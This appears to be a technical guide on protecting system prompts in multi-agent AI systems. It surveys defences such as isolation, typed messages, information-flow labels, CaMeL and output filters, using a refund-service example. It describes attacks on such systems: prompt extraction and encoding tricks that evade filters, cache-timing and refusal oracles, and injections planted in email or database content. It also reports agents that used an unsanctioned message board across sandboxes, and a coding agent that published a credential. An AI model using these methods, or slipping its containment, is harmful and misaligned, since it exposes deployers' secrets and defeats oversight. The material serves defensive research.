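Developers can change their settings so that fewer parties can read their prompts. OpenRouter lets them restrict a request to zero data retention (ZDR) endpoints or exclude providers that may store data, but it allows data collection by default. Opting out of training excludes only providers that train on prompts, so providers that store prompts without training on them can still receive them. Dragos recommends choosing the providers behind a gateway individually, checking that the settings change where requests go, and avoiding marketplaces.

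Using a provider directly lets the fewest outsiders read the prompts, although Dragos recorded some large American providers later opening links as well. Only a model on the shop's own hardware would keep the prompts from other companies. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list costs $6,950, and Dragos thinks self-hosting makes sense for most teams only for their most sensitive work.

It also makes the shop responsible for securing the server. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 AI endpoints exposed on the internet, and that only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, which requires credentials before it accepts a request. The count doesn't measure leaked prompts, but it suggests that many people who run their own AI services don't secure them well.

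### Samples and traces that outlast the request

A saved copy of a request can last for years. If the policy agent handles 10,000 claims a day and the application traces every request in full, the trace store gains 10,000 copies of the refund rule daily. Removing the rule from the prompt doesn't delete those copies.

Providers may also save requests. Together AI's *Security event* notifies customers of an incident involving some of the prompts they submitted in June and July 2026. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company had collected samples of requests to three models, mostly on four days, for software testing and kept them in a private Hugging Face repository. An AI coding agent working on one of the company's public projects then published a credential for that repository, and an outsider downloaded the samples.

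The samples included five decoy credentials planted by security researchers, presumably Moore's team. Without the decoys, the company might have taken much longer to discover the theft. The incident also shows how one leaked credential can expose the prompts of many unrelated businesses that have no control over the repository or the agent.

Other recent breaches involved similar records. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the provider Fireworks AI disclosed an incident that exposed customer data and some users' chats with Notion AI, the assistant in the note-taking application Notion. At NEAR AI, logs exposed two customers' API keys. The company could cancel those keys, but a shop whose refund rule leaks has to change how it handles refunds.

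### Shared caches and response times

A cache can leak a prompt to someone who never sees a copy of it. Before a model writes the first token of its reply, it has to process every token in the request. Many requests begin with the same system prompt, so providers often save the results of that work and reuse them when another request starts with identical text. The time before the reply starts is then roughly

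*T* = *a* + *b* (*n* − *m*)

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the request, *m* is the number of those tokens, counted from the start, that match cached text, *b* is the time to process one new token and *a* is a fixed delay. If different customers share the cache, one customer can infer from a fast reply that another has recently sent the same text.

Suppose a fraudster has recovered the policy agent's whole 2,000-token prompt except for the dollar limit, which comes halfway through. The fraudster opens an account with the shop's model provider and sends the prompt with different limits: $10, $20, $30 and so on. If *a* is 100 milliseconds and *b* is 0.2, the results look like this:

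| Limit in the guess | Matching tokens | Time before the reply starts |
|---|---|---|
| $70 | 1,000 | 300 ms |
| $80 | 2,000 | 100 ms |
| $90 | 1,000 | 300 ms |

If the guessed number is wrong, the prompt no longer matches the cached one, and the model has to process the second half again. Twenty guesses would cover every multiple of $10 up to $200. The guessing doesn't involve the policy agent and wouldn't appear in the shop's own records.

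An attacker who knows less could try to build the prompt from the beginning, one token at a time. With 1,000 plausible choices for each of ten tokens, confirming each token before guessing the next takes at most 10,000 guesses, while guessing all ten at once could take 1,000¹⁰. But one extra matching token saves only 0.2 milliseconds in this example, which ordinary variation in network speed would hide. Some caches also match only whole blocks of tokens, so an attacker has to guess an entire block correctly to see any difference.

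Repeating a measurement is also awkward, because the attacker's own guess goes into the cache and makes the next identical request fast. The attacker also needs to use the same model while the shop's prompt is in the cache. The guess has to start at the beginning of the request, including any tool descriptions that come before the prompt. A customer typing into the refund chatbot can't do this, because the application always puts the shop's instructions before the customer's message.

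Separate caches for each customer prevent the attack. A provider can do this by adding a secret value for each customer to the key that it uses to look up saved text:

key = *H*(customer's secret, tokens)

*H* is a hash function, which turns its input into a short code that is practically unique. The fraudster's account has a different secret from the shop's, so the same prompt produces a different key that never matches the shop's. The shop still gets fast replies when it reuses its own prompt.

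A gateway can undo this protection by sending all its customers' requests through one account, because the provider may then treat those customers as one and let them share a cache. To prevent this, the gateway would have to identify each request's customer to the provider or use a separate account for each customer.

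## Keeping agents' prompts apart by design

An agent cannot reveal text it never received. If the policy agent's prompt has never been in the writer agent's input, no request to the writer can extract it. Isolation gives each agent only the text, tools and permissions its task needs, which security engineers call least privilege. A successful extraction then exposes one agent's prompt instead of all of them.

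Isolation can't protect an agent's own prompt from whoever talks to that agent. An agent needs its instructions in its input, so anyone who receives free text from it may receive some of them. Prompts can also spread between agents whose inputs are separate. The agents that MASLeak attacked had separate prompts, but each one disclosed its own and passed it along the chain. Developers therefore have to control what agents send as well as what they start with, which often means changing a framework's defaults.

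### Credentials and access checks in code

Information is easiest to protect when no agent needs it in its prompt. OWASP advises storing credentials outside prompts, along with database names, user roles and the structure of permissions. When the policy agent needs to see an order, it can call a tool with the order number. The code behind the tool supplies the database password and checks that the order belongs to the customer. An attacker who extracts the agent's whole prompt therefore doesn't get the password, and if the attacker persuades the agent to request another customer's order, the tool returns an error.

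The code should take the customer's identity from the login session rather than from the agent, because an attacker could get the agent to supply someone else's name. OWASP also wants these checks to be deterministic, so that the same request always gets the same answer, and auditable, so that someone can verify afterwards what happened. The main drawback is the engineering time. Writing "Discuss only the customer's own orders" in a prompt takes a minute, while a developer has to add the equivalent check to every tool that reads orders.

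### A separate context for each agent

The next measure is to build each agent's request separately, with its own system prompt, tool descriptions and documents. This prevents the software from copying one agent's instructions into another's input, which happened in early versions of AutoGen.

Separating agents usually requires more model calls, and an agent that lacks background may ask for something the customer has already explained. OpenAI advises developers to split off a specialist only when the next step needs different instructions, tools or policy. A confidential rule seems reason enough to keep the policy agent apart from the writer. Splitting the writer into separate agents for greetings and apologies would add calls without protecting any confidential information.

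### Typed messages instead of free text

Typed messages apply an output schema between agents, so that they exchange dates, numbers or choices from a list instead of free text. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) gives the example of a calendar assistant. One agent reads an email thread and extracts a list of suggested meeting times. A second agent, which can open the user's calendar, receives the list but never sees the emails, so an instruction hidden in an email can't reach it. The same restriction could also stop the first agent from leaking its own prompt to the second. The policy agent's three permitted answers are also typed messages.

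A field with *k* possible values can carry at most log₂ *k* bits. *L3M* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, applies this limit to an agent that can answer only with one of three words. Each answer carries at most log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.58, as long as the call's timing and failures reveal nothing more.

An attacker who has taken control of the policy agent with a prompt injection could make it spell out its prompt in coded decisions. If each of the prompt's 2,000 tokens takes about five bits to encode, the attacker needs about 10,000 bits, or roughly 6,300 claims. The dollar limit takes far fewer. If the attacker knows that it is a multiple of $10 up to $200, there are only 20 possibilities, and three coded decisions can distinguish 27. Typed messages therefore protect a long prompt far better than a single number.

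Small details of the format can also carry information, such as the length of the list in the calendar design, where the first agent chooses how many time slots to include.

The main drawback is that agents can't pass on anything the developer didn't anticipate. If a customer writes that the headphones overheated and burned her ear, the agent can't report this with any of the three answers. The shop could add a fourth answer that refers the claim to a person.

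### Handoffs with selected history

The Agents SDK passes the whole conversation to the next agent by default, but a developer can attach an input filter, a function that receives the history and returns the version that agent will see. OpenAI provides a filter that removes tool calls. UK AISI's Inspect also has one, and an output filter that adds only an agent's last message to the shared conversation.

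Neither kind of filter checks what the remaining messages contain. Removing tool calls would keep a retrieved policy document from the writer, but the writer would still see any message in which the policy agent quoted it. An agent is also most likely to explain its decision in its last message. A safer filter would build a new history from approved items, such as the customer's messages and the typed decision. The summarisers and filters tested against MASLeak started from the full text, and most system prompts got through them.

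A handoff can also carry typed data, but the example in OpenAI's documentation is an escalation reason that the model writes as free text. A fixed list of reasons would be better for the refund service. Any filter may remove useful information, which the customer may then have to repeat.

### Permissions on the message bus

If the agents communicate over a message bus, the bus can control which of them may publish or read each topic. Each agent has to connect under its own name for this to work. NATS's *Authorization*, part of the documentation for an open-source bus, describes a user's permissions as two lists, one of topics the user may publish to and one of topics the user may read. For the refund service, the lists might look like this:

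| Agent | May publish to | May read |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher | Claims, reply requests | Decisions, draft replies |
| Policy agent | Decisions | Claims |
| Writer | Draft replies | Reply requests |

An attacker who takes control of the writer now can't question the policy agent directly, because the writer can't publish to the claims topic. The writer also can't read the decisions topic, so it doesn't see any explanation the policy agent puts there by mistake. But the bus doesn't check the contents of messages, so the dispatcher could still copy the explanation into its request to the writer.

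The message buses Kafka and NATS have nearly opposite access defaults. According to Apache Kafka's *Authorization and ACLs*, only administrators can access a topic with no access rules, although one setting opens such topics to everyone. In NATS, a user with no permissions block can publish and read everything. Once a developer lists some permitted topics, NATS denies the rest. But it treats an empty list of topics for publishing as no list, so a developer who writes one to stop an agent from publishing instead lets it publish anywhere.

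Short lists also cause faults. If a developer forgets a topic that an agent needs, the agent's requests may time out, and the explanation appears only in the server's log. To avoid this, NATS suggests permitting a whole family of topics, such as every topic whose name begins with "orders". However, the permission also covers any confidential topic that someone later adds to the family.

Replies need their own access restrictions. NATS's *Private Inbox* describes two users, Joe and Pam, who send requests to the same service. Replies go to temporary addresses that share a prefix, and both users need permission to read addresses with that prefix, so Pam can read replies meant for Joe. The writer agent could read the policy agent's replies to the dispatcher in the same way. Giving each user a different reply prefix, and permission to read only addresses with that prefix, prevents this.

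### Separate processes, stores and caches

Bus permissions do little if all the agents run inside one program, because that program holds every agent's prompt and password in memory. *Quine* (2026) runs each agent as a separate operating-system process. The operating system prevents one process from reading or changing another's memory, and can restrict each process's network access and privileges. Quine also sends an agent's instructions and data through different channels, which makes it harder for data to pass as instructions. The paper presents this as a separation in the design, not a complete guarantee of security.

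Each process also needs its own credentials. If the writer can log in to the prompt store as an administrator, separate memory doesn't protect the policy prompt. With this separation, the shop has to run more processes, manage more passwords and look for faults in several places. It should also test that the separation works. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate sandboxes had used an unsanctioned message board.

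If a software company sells the refund service to many shops, a mistake in one permission list could show one shop's prompts to another. NATS's *Accounts and multitenancy* describes a firmer boundary, in which each customer has an account with its own topics and saved messages. Messages don't pass between accounts, even if both use the same topic name, unless someone deliberately sets up sharing. One setting can weaken this separation by placing visitors who haven't logged in inside an existing account.

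The company would need to separate its prompt stores and caches in the same way. Each shop would then have its own copy of any shared text, which would take more storage and make caching save less work. Separate accounts also would not help if an intruder took over the server that runs them all, as happened at some model providers.

### Following the rule with an information-flow label

The policy agent may read the refund rule and send messages to the dispatcher. Each permission is reasonable, but together they let the agent pass the rule to the dispatcher. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes access control as a yes-or-no gate and contrasts it with information-flow control, which tracks data even after someone has opened it. Every piece of data carries a label showing how confidential it is. When software combines two pieces, it also combines their labels. Before data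 moves to a new recipient, code checks whether the label allows it.

In one scheme described by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, the label is a list of permitted readers. Data made from *x* and *y* is open only to people who may read both:

readers(*x* with *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

In the refund service, the labels for the $62 headphones would be:

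| Data | Permitted readers |
|---|---|
| Customer's claim | Customer, dispatcher, policy agent, writer |
| Policy agent's system prompt | Policy agent |
| Policy agent's output | Policy agent |

The output takes the stricter label because the model read both the claim and the prompt, and the software can't reliably tell which one influenced a particular word. If the policy agent writes, "No pictures needed for anything below eighty dollars," the code blocks the message before it reaches the dispatcher. The label check doesn't depend on wording, so it catches this paraphrase, which a substring match would miss.

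The check also blocks the word "approve". Everything the policy agent writes comes from an input that includes its confidential prompt, so the check treats all of it as confidential. The problem grows as labelled data spreads through a system, an effect researchers call label creep. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) applies the same rule to personal records. Once an agent reads a protected record, its whole context takes on that record's label.

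The usual remedy is declassification, in which code relaxes a label under conditions the developer has set. Costa and colleagues include a value's type in its label, so a policy can treat a choice from three answers differently from free text. The shop could let the dispatcher read any policy decision limited to "approve", "refuse" or "ask for photographs". The customer would then still get an answer while the explanation stayed blocked.

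*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) examines how the burden of enforcement depends on task complexity, the number of agents, the links between them and which agents hold sensitive tools. It identifies declassification and better isolation of each agent's context as two ways to reduce label creep. Labels therefore work best alongside the simpler measures. If the shop merged its three agents into one, every reply to a customer would carry the refund rule's label.

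### Microsoft's Fides

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built Fides, which applies labels to a single agent and its tools. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation so far, Fides stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool without reading the contents. It can also have a second model, which has no tools, answer a question about the contents. The conversation keeps its original label, so the agent can still use tools that the stricter label would have ruled out.

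Fides guarantees explicit secrecy, meaning protected data doesn't flow directly to anyone not allowed to have it. It doesn't cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee but judged it too restrictive, because an agent that had read anything secret could hardly use a tool with publicly visible effects. In the refund service, Fides could keep the sentence about $80 from reaching a customer, but the customer could still notice which claims the service approves.

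Fides also labels system messages as public by default, and Costa and colleagues' threat model assumes that attackers may know them. To protect a prompt, a developer would have to change its label, and the agent would then start every conversation with its context labelled confidential.

The researchers tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated environments and a set of prompt injections. These are the percentages of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking:

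| Version | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary agent, policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| Fides, policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

Fides completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same policy checks, which is the result Costa and colleagues emphasise. It completed about 34 percentage points fewer than the unprotected agent. They also report a loss of only 6.3%, measured with OpenAI's o1 model and the policy checks turned off. With the checks on, using o1 increased Fides's advantage over the basic agent to 16%.

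In return, the policy checks stopped every injection that broke a policy, while 152 injections succeeded against the unprotected agent. The policies were meant to block some of the lost tasks, such as paying a bill according to instructions in an untrusted file.

These experiments hid data from the model only when it came from an untrusted source, not when it was confidential, so they don't show how many more tasks an agent would fail if a developer used Fides to protect the agent's prompt.

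### CaMeL with more than one agent

Google DeepMind's CaMeL uses two models. The first receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a program to carry out the task. The second processes untrusted data, such as emails, but can't call tools. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Untrusted data can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a step. Developers can set policies that control which data may go to which tool or person.

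In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested whether this guarantee survives when several CaMeL agents work together. They asked an orchestrator to send Julie a Slack message summarizing some job applicants. One agent read the applicants' details from a database, and another could send Slack messages and emails. All three ran on GPT-5.2. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outsider.

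The first two agents treated the planted instruction as data. But the orchestrator put the resulting summary into its request to the third agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from a trusted user and sent the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove under mild assumptions that it is possible in any hierarchy of two or more such agents if at least one tool returns untrusted data.

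The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request that one agent sends another into an instruction and a set of variables. Software keeps all tool output out of the instruction, and each variable carries a record of where its contents came from.

Without CaMeL, injections succeeded in 12.9% of cases on average across five models. Protecting each agent separately reduced this to 0.2%, and multi-CaMeL reduced it to zero. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without protection, although the researchers caution that stronger attacks might have worked.

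They measured the loss of task performance on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for an orchestrator and four subagents. These are the average reductions in the share of tasks completed, in percentage points:

| Models | CaMeL on each agent | Further loss with multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 21.6 | 3.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 | 13.4 | 0.85 |

Most failures occurred because the first model has to write its program before it sees any data. If the data showed that the task needed an extra step, the agent often could not add it. The two strongest models had smaller losses, which suggests that the losses will continue to shrink.

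The researchers ran CaMeL without any confidentiality policies, so these results concern injection, not prompt secrecy. But boundary laundering could also affect labels. If the label on the policy agent's explanation disappeared when the message reached the dispatcher, the dispatcher's software could not use it to keep the explanation from the writer. Multi-CaMeL keeps such information attached to variables as they pass between agents, and a developer could use it to enforce a confidentiality policy across the whole system.

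### An experiment on privilege separation

Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested a simpler design without labels. The attacks came from LLMail-Inject, a public challenge in which entrants wrote emails intended to make an assistant send an unauthorised message. Cheng and Tsao ran 22,899 of these attacks against a single gpt-5-mini agent in OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, and 649 succeeded.

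They then divided the work between a reader and an actor. The reader saw the emails, and its only tool stored a summary. The actor could send email but saw only the summary. In some versions, the summary had to follow a fixed format with fields for the sender, subject, contents and actions to take. The researchers repeated the 649 attacks on each version:

| Version | Successful attacks | Success rate |
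|---|---|---|
| One agent, fixed format | 92 | 14.18% |
| Two agents, free text | 2 | 0.31% |
| Two agents, fixed format | 0 | 0% |

Dividing the tools between two agents mattered much more than the format. The improvement over the original agent is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded once against that agent, and some might have failed on a second attempt. They also didn't test attacks written to get past the new design.

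The experiment tested resistance to injection, not prompt secrecy. In the version where no attacks succeeded, 63.7% of the reader's summaries still contained material from the injection, which did no harm because the actor didn't obey it. If those summaries had contained the reader's system prompt instead, the prompt would have leaked as soon as the actor received them. The format couldn't prevent this because it included free-text fields, so a developer who wants to protect a prompt needs stricter fields than Cheng and Tsao used.

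### The refund rule in code

The refund service can avoid most of these difficulties by taking the rule out of the policy agent's prompt. The policy agent would read the customer's message and return only an order number and a fault type chosen from a list. Code would check that the customer placed the order, look up the price and compare it with a limit in a settings file that no agent can open. The code would then give the writer one of the three answers.

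The code should get the price from the shop's records. If it relied on the policy agent, an attacker could persuade the agent to report a $620 item as costing $62.

An attacker who extracted every prompt in this system would learn how the shop classifies faults, but not the limit. The limit wouldn't reach the gateway or the model provider, or appear in stored model requests, but the settings file would still need protection. The method works only for rules that a developer can express as code. An instruction to be wary of customers whose stories sound rehearsed requires judgement, so it would have to stay in a prompt.

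Customers can still learn the limit from the decisions. Suppose a fraudster knows that the shop asks for photographs above some limit, and guesses that the limit is a multiple of $10 up to $200. Each claim can rule out about half of the remaining possibilities:

| Price of item claimed | Answer | Limits still possible |
|---|---|---|
| $105 | Ask for photographs | $10 to $100 |
| $55 | Approve | $60 to $100 |
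| $75 | Approve | $80 to $100 |
| $85 | Ask for photographs | $80 |

Four claims are enough here, and five would be enough for any limit in that range. The fraudster has to buy items at suitable prices but also collects $130 in refunds. No isolation between agents can prevent this, because the customer needs to know the decision.

The shop could limit the number of claims per account, though a fraudster might open several accounts. It could also ask for photographs at random in perhaps one in five claims below the limit. A fraudster could still find the limit soon, because an approval without photographs would prove that the price was below it, and three requests for photographs in a row at the same price would happen less than 1% of the time if the price were below the limit. But even a fraudster who knew the limit would face a one-in-five chance of being asked for photographs on each false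 claim. Honest customers would face the same chance, so the shop would have to weigh the protection against the inconvenience to them.

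## Data-loss prevention for prompt text

Rules that need judgement have to stay in an agent's prompt, where anyone who talks to the agent may be able to extract them. Data-loss prevention (DLP) software can still inspect outgoing text and block or mask confidential content. OWASP prefers this kind of independent check to an instruction in the prompt, because a model may not follow the instruction.

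Suppose the shop has left its refund rule, "Approve any claim under $80 without asking for photographs", in the policy agent's prompt. The filter has to detect that rule in whatever form a model sends it.

### Four filters and one sentence

The simplest filter checks for runs of consecutive words (n-grams) that also appear in the prompt. The others check for a planted string, text with a similar meaning, or anything a second model classifies as a leak.

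| Filter | Preparation | Check on each reply |
|---|---|---|
| Five-word overlap | List every run of five words in the prompt, ignoring capitals and punctuation | Block the reply if it contains any run on the list |
| Canary | Put a random string in the prompt | Block the reply if it contains the string |
| Embedding similarity | Compute an embedding for each sentence of the prompt | Compute an embedding for each sentence of the reply, and block the reply if any pair has a cosine similarity above 0.8 |
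| Judge | Give a second model the confidential rule | Ask the second model whether a reader could learn the rule from the reply, and block the reply if the answer is yes |

The rule might reach a customer in five forms. The first is an exact copy. The second is a paraphrase: "For items costing less than eighty dollars we refund straight away and nobody has to send pictures." The third is a French translation. The fourth moves every letter one place forward in the alphabet, so that "Approve" becomes "Bqqspwf". The fifth splits the rule across three replies, which contain "Approve any claim", "under $80" and "without asking for photographs".

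| Version | Five-word overlap | Canary | Embedding similarity | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | Caught | Missed | Caught | Probably caught |
| Paraphrased | Missed | Missed | Probably caught | Probably caught |
| Translated | Missed | Missed | Depends on the embedding model | Probably caught |
| Encoded | Missed | Missed | Probably missed | Caught if the judge can decode it |
| Split | Missed | Missed | Possibly missed | Caught if the judge reads all three replies |

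The first two columns follow from the wording alone. The last two are predictions, since they depend on which models the shop uses.

The split version gets past the overlap filter because its longest fragment has only four words. The filter could join each customer's replies before checking them, but a greeting between two fragments would defeat that. If it looked for runs of two words instead, it would block every reply that contained "asking for".

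A canary is a string planted in a prompt to reveal leaks. It can detect a copy of the whole prompt or of the part around the string, but it misses a sentence copied exactly from elsewhere in the prompt. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) examined two open-source tools, Vigil and Rebuff, which put a canary at the start of the system prompt. Vigil's check missed some prompt leaks even after the researchers modified it.

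Encoded text can be detected because tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, give common words a token each and break unfamiliar strings into small pieces. *Broken-Token* (2025) detects disguised requests by their low average number of characters per token. The refund rule has 59 characters. If it takes 12 tokens in plain English and 30 in the alphabet code, the average falls from about 4.9 characters per token to about 2. The same test might work on replies, although order numbers and web addresses could also trigger it.

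If the application streams its replies, an overlap filter that looks for five-word runs has to hold back the latest four words. Otherwise, the customer will have read most of a run before the filter can recognise it. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for canaries in retrieved documents. The software divides the reply into short blocks and checks each block together with the one before it, so that it can detect a canary split across two blocks.

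### Tests of output filters

*Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* tested a five-word overlap filter in 2023. The filter cut the success rate of ordinary extraction requests to 0% on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, an open-weight model. To get around it, the researchers asked the models to put a symbol between words or to use an alphabet code, then reversed the change.

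| Model | Prompts recovered despite the filter |
|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0–0.2% |
| Vicuna 1.3 33B | 24–46% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 68–80% |

Nearly all the successes came from the symbols, because none of the three models could use the alphabet code reliably. The more capable models evaded the filter more often because they were better at following the instructions for disguising the text. Today's models are far better at this kind of task, but the newest ones also refuse extraction requests more often.

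A newer comparison, in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, used four open-weight models. These are the results for two of them against PLeak, the automated attack that optimises the wording of its queries. Both measures run from 0 to 1:

| Defence | Llama 3.2: exact match | Llama 3.2: similarity of meaning | Qwen 2.5: exact match | Qwen 2.5: similarity of meaning |
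|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Output filter | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| PromptKeeper | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| AdvGuard | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The output filter removed most exact copies of the prompt but left much of its meaning. It would mostly keep a competitor from getting the shop's exact wording, but a fraudster might still learn the dollar limit.

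### PromptKeeper

*PromptKeeper* avoids comparing the reply's wording with the prompt's. It tests whether the reply looks like one that the model wrote with the prompt or without it. For a reply of *n* tokens, it calculates the average log-probability

*M* = (1/*n*) Σ log *P*(token | system prompt, question, earlier tokens)

Before the service opens, the developer collects many replies written with the prompt and many written without it, and works out how often each value of *M* occurs in the two groups. For each new reply, PromptKeeper then calculates

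Λ = (frequency of *M* with the prompt) / (frequency of *M* without the prompt)

If Λ is low, the reply resembles those written without the prompt, and the customer receives it. If Λ is high, PromptKeeper discards the reply and has the model write another using a dummy prompt of similar length that contains only general instructions. The cut-off is chosen to let about 5% of leaking replies through.

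The test on Llama 3.1 8B measured how similar the attacker's text was to the true prompt, on a scale with a maximum of 100. The last row shows the score an attacker would get against a model with no system prompt.

| Defence | Extraction requests | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| Instruction not to reveal the prompt | 90.0 | 89.0 |
| Embedding filter | 78.7 | 89.1 |
| PromptKeeper | 73.1 | 85.0 |
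| No system prompt | 73.2 | 83.0 |

The second column comes from output2prompt, which reconstructs a prompt from answers to everyday questions. PromptKeeper did well against both attacks. The embedding filter was much weaker against output2prompt, and it also failed when an attacker asked for a French translation, because its embedding model was trained mainly on English.

PromptKeeper did less well in an independent test. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* used 50 realistic system prompts and had a model rate leakage from 1 to 10. PromptKeeper scored about 2.5 on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B but 5.85 on Llama 3.1 8B, where its original evaluation had found almost no leakage. Four simple defences that only add text to the prompt scored between 5.6 and 7.1 on that model. PromptKeeper also lowered the quality of ordinary replies, which were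 rated 4.0 to 5.6 across the three models, compared with 6.0 to 7.6 for the simple defences.

The researchers blame false alarms. Harmless replies to open-ended questions vary so much in probability that the test wrongly flags many of them as leaks. PromptKeeper's definition of a leak probably contributes, because it counts any dependence on the prompt as a disclosure, and a reply that follows the shop's instructions has to depend on them. A replacement generated with a dummy prompt also won't be based on the refund policy, so the shop would have to make sure that the replacement couldn't change the decision.

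PromptKeeper also needs the probability of every token, which many commercial APIs don't provide. A prompt that changes with each request would need new reference figures each time, unless the developer could prepare them for a small set of templates.

### Screening requests before the model answers

Some detectors look for the attack instead of the leak. They don't need a copy of the prompt, but an unfamiliar attack can get past them. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* tested AdvGuard and two free tools on the 2023 extraction requests and on attacks from LeakAgent, which trains a model to write them. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught at least 94% of the 2023 requests but only about 35% of LeakAgent's attacks. LLM Guard caught at least 92% of the 2023 requests and about 71% of LeakAgent's attacks. AdvGuard caught at least 91% of the 2023 requests and 94% of LeakAgent's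 attacks.

Prompt-injection detectors don't work well on extraction requests either. One such detector, DataSentinel, caught 38.3% of the extraction requests in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, probably because many of them never try to replace the model's task.

AdvGuard's main advantage is that it compares related queries, but it does so only after a group of them reaches 30. Until then it judges each message separately. MASLeak needed fewer than ten queries on average to extract a whole system's configuration, so it would usually finish before the comparison began.

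*The Model's Tell* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes LeakGauge, which uses the target model to detect extraction requests. LeakGauge adds a short sentence after the user's request, stating that the model will now give its system prompt, and measures the probability the model assigns to each word of that sentence. Extraction requests and harmless questions produce different patterns of probabilities, which a very small neural network converts into a risk score. LeakGauge then removes the sentence, and the model can answer as usual.

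In tests on Llama 3.1 8B with attacks not used in training, LeakGauge caught 96.3% of attacks at a 5% false alarm rate and added about 10 milliseconds per request. At the same false alarm rate, Prompt Guard 2 caught 33.3% as released and 85.4% after further training. A language model acting as judge was also fairly accurate, but took more than two seconds. LeakGauge's signal also worked on ten other open-weight models, including the very large Kimi K3.

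LeakGauge could suit a multi-agent system because it works on an agent's complete input. If the dispatcher rewrote a customer's extraction request, the policy agent's model might still react to the new version. But LeakGauge needs the probabilities of input tokens, so in practice the shop would have to run its own models.

### When a block confirms a guess

An attacker can learn from a visible refusal that a guess was right. Every five-word run in the nine-word refund rule includes "$80". Suppose a fraudster asks the writer to repeat the rule with a limit of $70. The resulting sentence shares no five-word run with the prompt, so the filter lets it through. If the fraudster tries $80, the filter blocks it. As with a shared cache, 20 guesses would be enough to find the limit, even if the writer had no access to the rule.

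*PromptKeeper* demonstrates this with an email assistant whose confidential prompt set a 100-word limit. The researchers had the assistant repeat sentences that stated different limits between 20 and 200. When the software answered suspected leaks with silence, it was silent only for guesses close to 100. When it instead had the model write a new reply with the dummy prompt, the assistant repeated every guess, and the attacker learned nothing. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* recommends limiting how often a user can send requests, but only a very strict limit would prevent 20 guesses.

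The filter makes this mistake because it reads only the reply. Feng and Stiller (2026) point out in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* that such a check can't tell whether protected text came from the model's instructions or from the user's own message. The shop could let the filter ignore anything the customer had just typed. But if a customer asked whether the limit was $80 and the writer answered "Yes", the reply would contain no prompt text for the first three filters to find. Only a judge that read both the question and the answer could catch the leak.

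Some leaks depend even less on the secret's wording. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026), a model with a PIN in its hidden context wrote lists on other subjects. Given these lists, a detector picked the right PIN out of five 79.2% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The effect disappeared when the lists hardly varied, and recovering a whole PIN was much harder. Filing claims is therefore a more practical way to discover a refund limit.

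### Where to put the filter

A filter protects only the text that passes through it.

| Position | What it can check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | Replies to customers | Messages between agents, tool calls and logs |
| Message bus | Messages that agents publish | Tool calls, and agents that call each other directly |
| Tool calls | Data on its way to a tool, such as the courier's | Replies to customers and messages between agents |
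| Log writer | Records before the software saves them | Text that has already reached a customer, agent or tool |

El Yagoubi and colleagues found that checking only the final output, where most developers would start, missed a leak in 41.7% of all their traces. A filter on the bus would catch many of those leaks. It would need rules for which agents may read which prompt, and would probably have to ignore standard phrases that several prompts share. No position in the table protects the prompt from the gateway or the model provider.

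The log writer is the best place for a simple overlap filter. A trace of a model request includes the prompt word for word, and the software already has that text, so it can replace the prompt with a version number before saving the trace. The filter would not remove paraphrases of the prompt from the agents' messages.

Checking every message with a judge would be slow and expensive. *MASTER* (2025) ranks agents by role and position in the system, and monitors the important ones more often. In the refund service, that would mean watching the policy agent more closely than the dispatcher. When MASTER's detector finds a possible prompt leak, it sends the agent a warning, but a shop that wanted to protect the rule would also need to stop the message.

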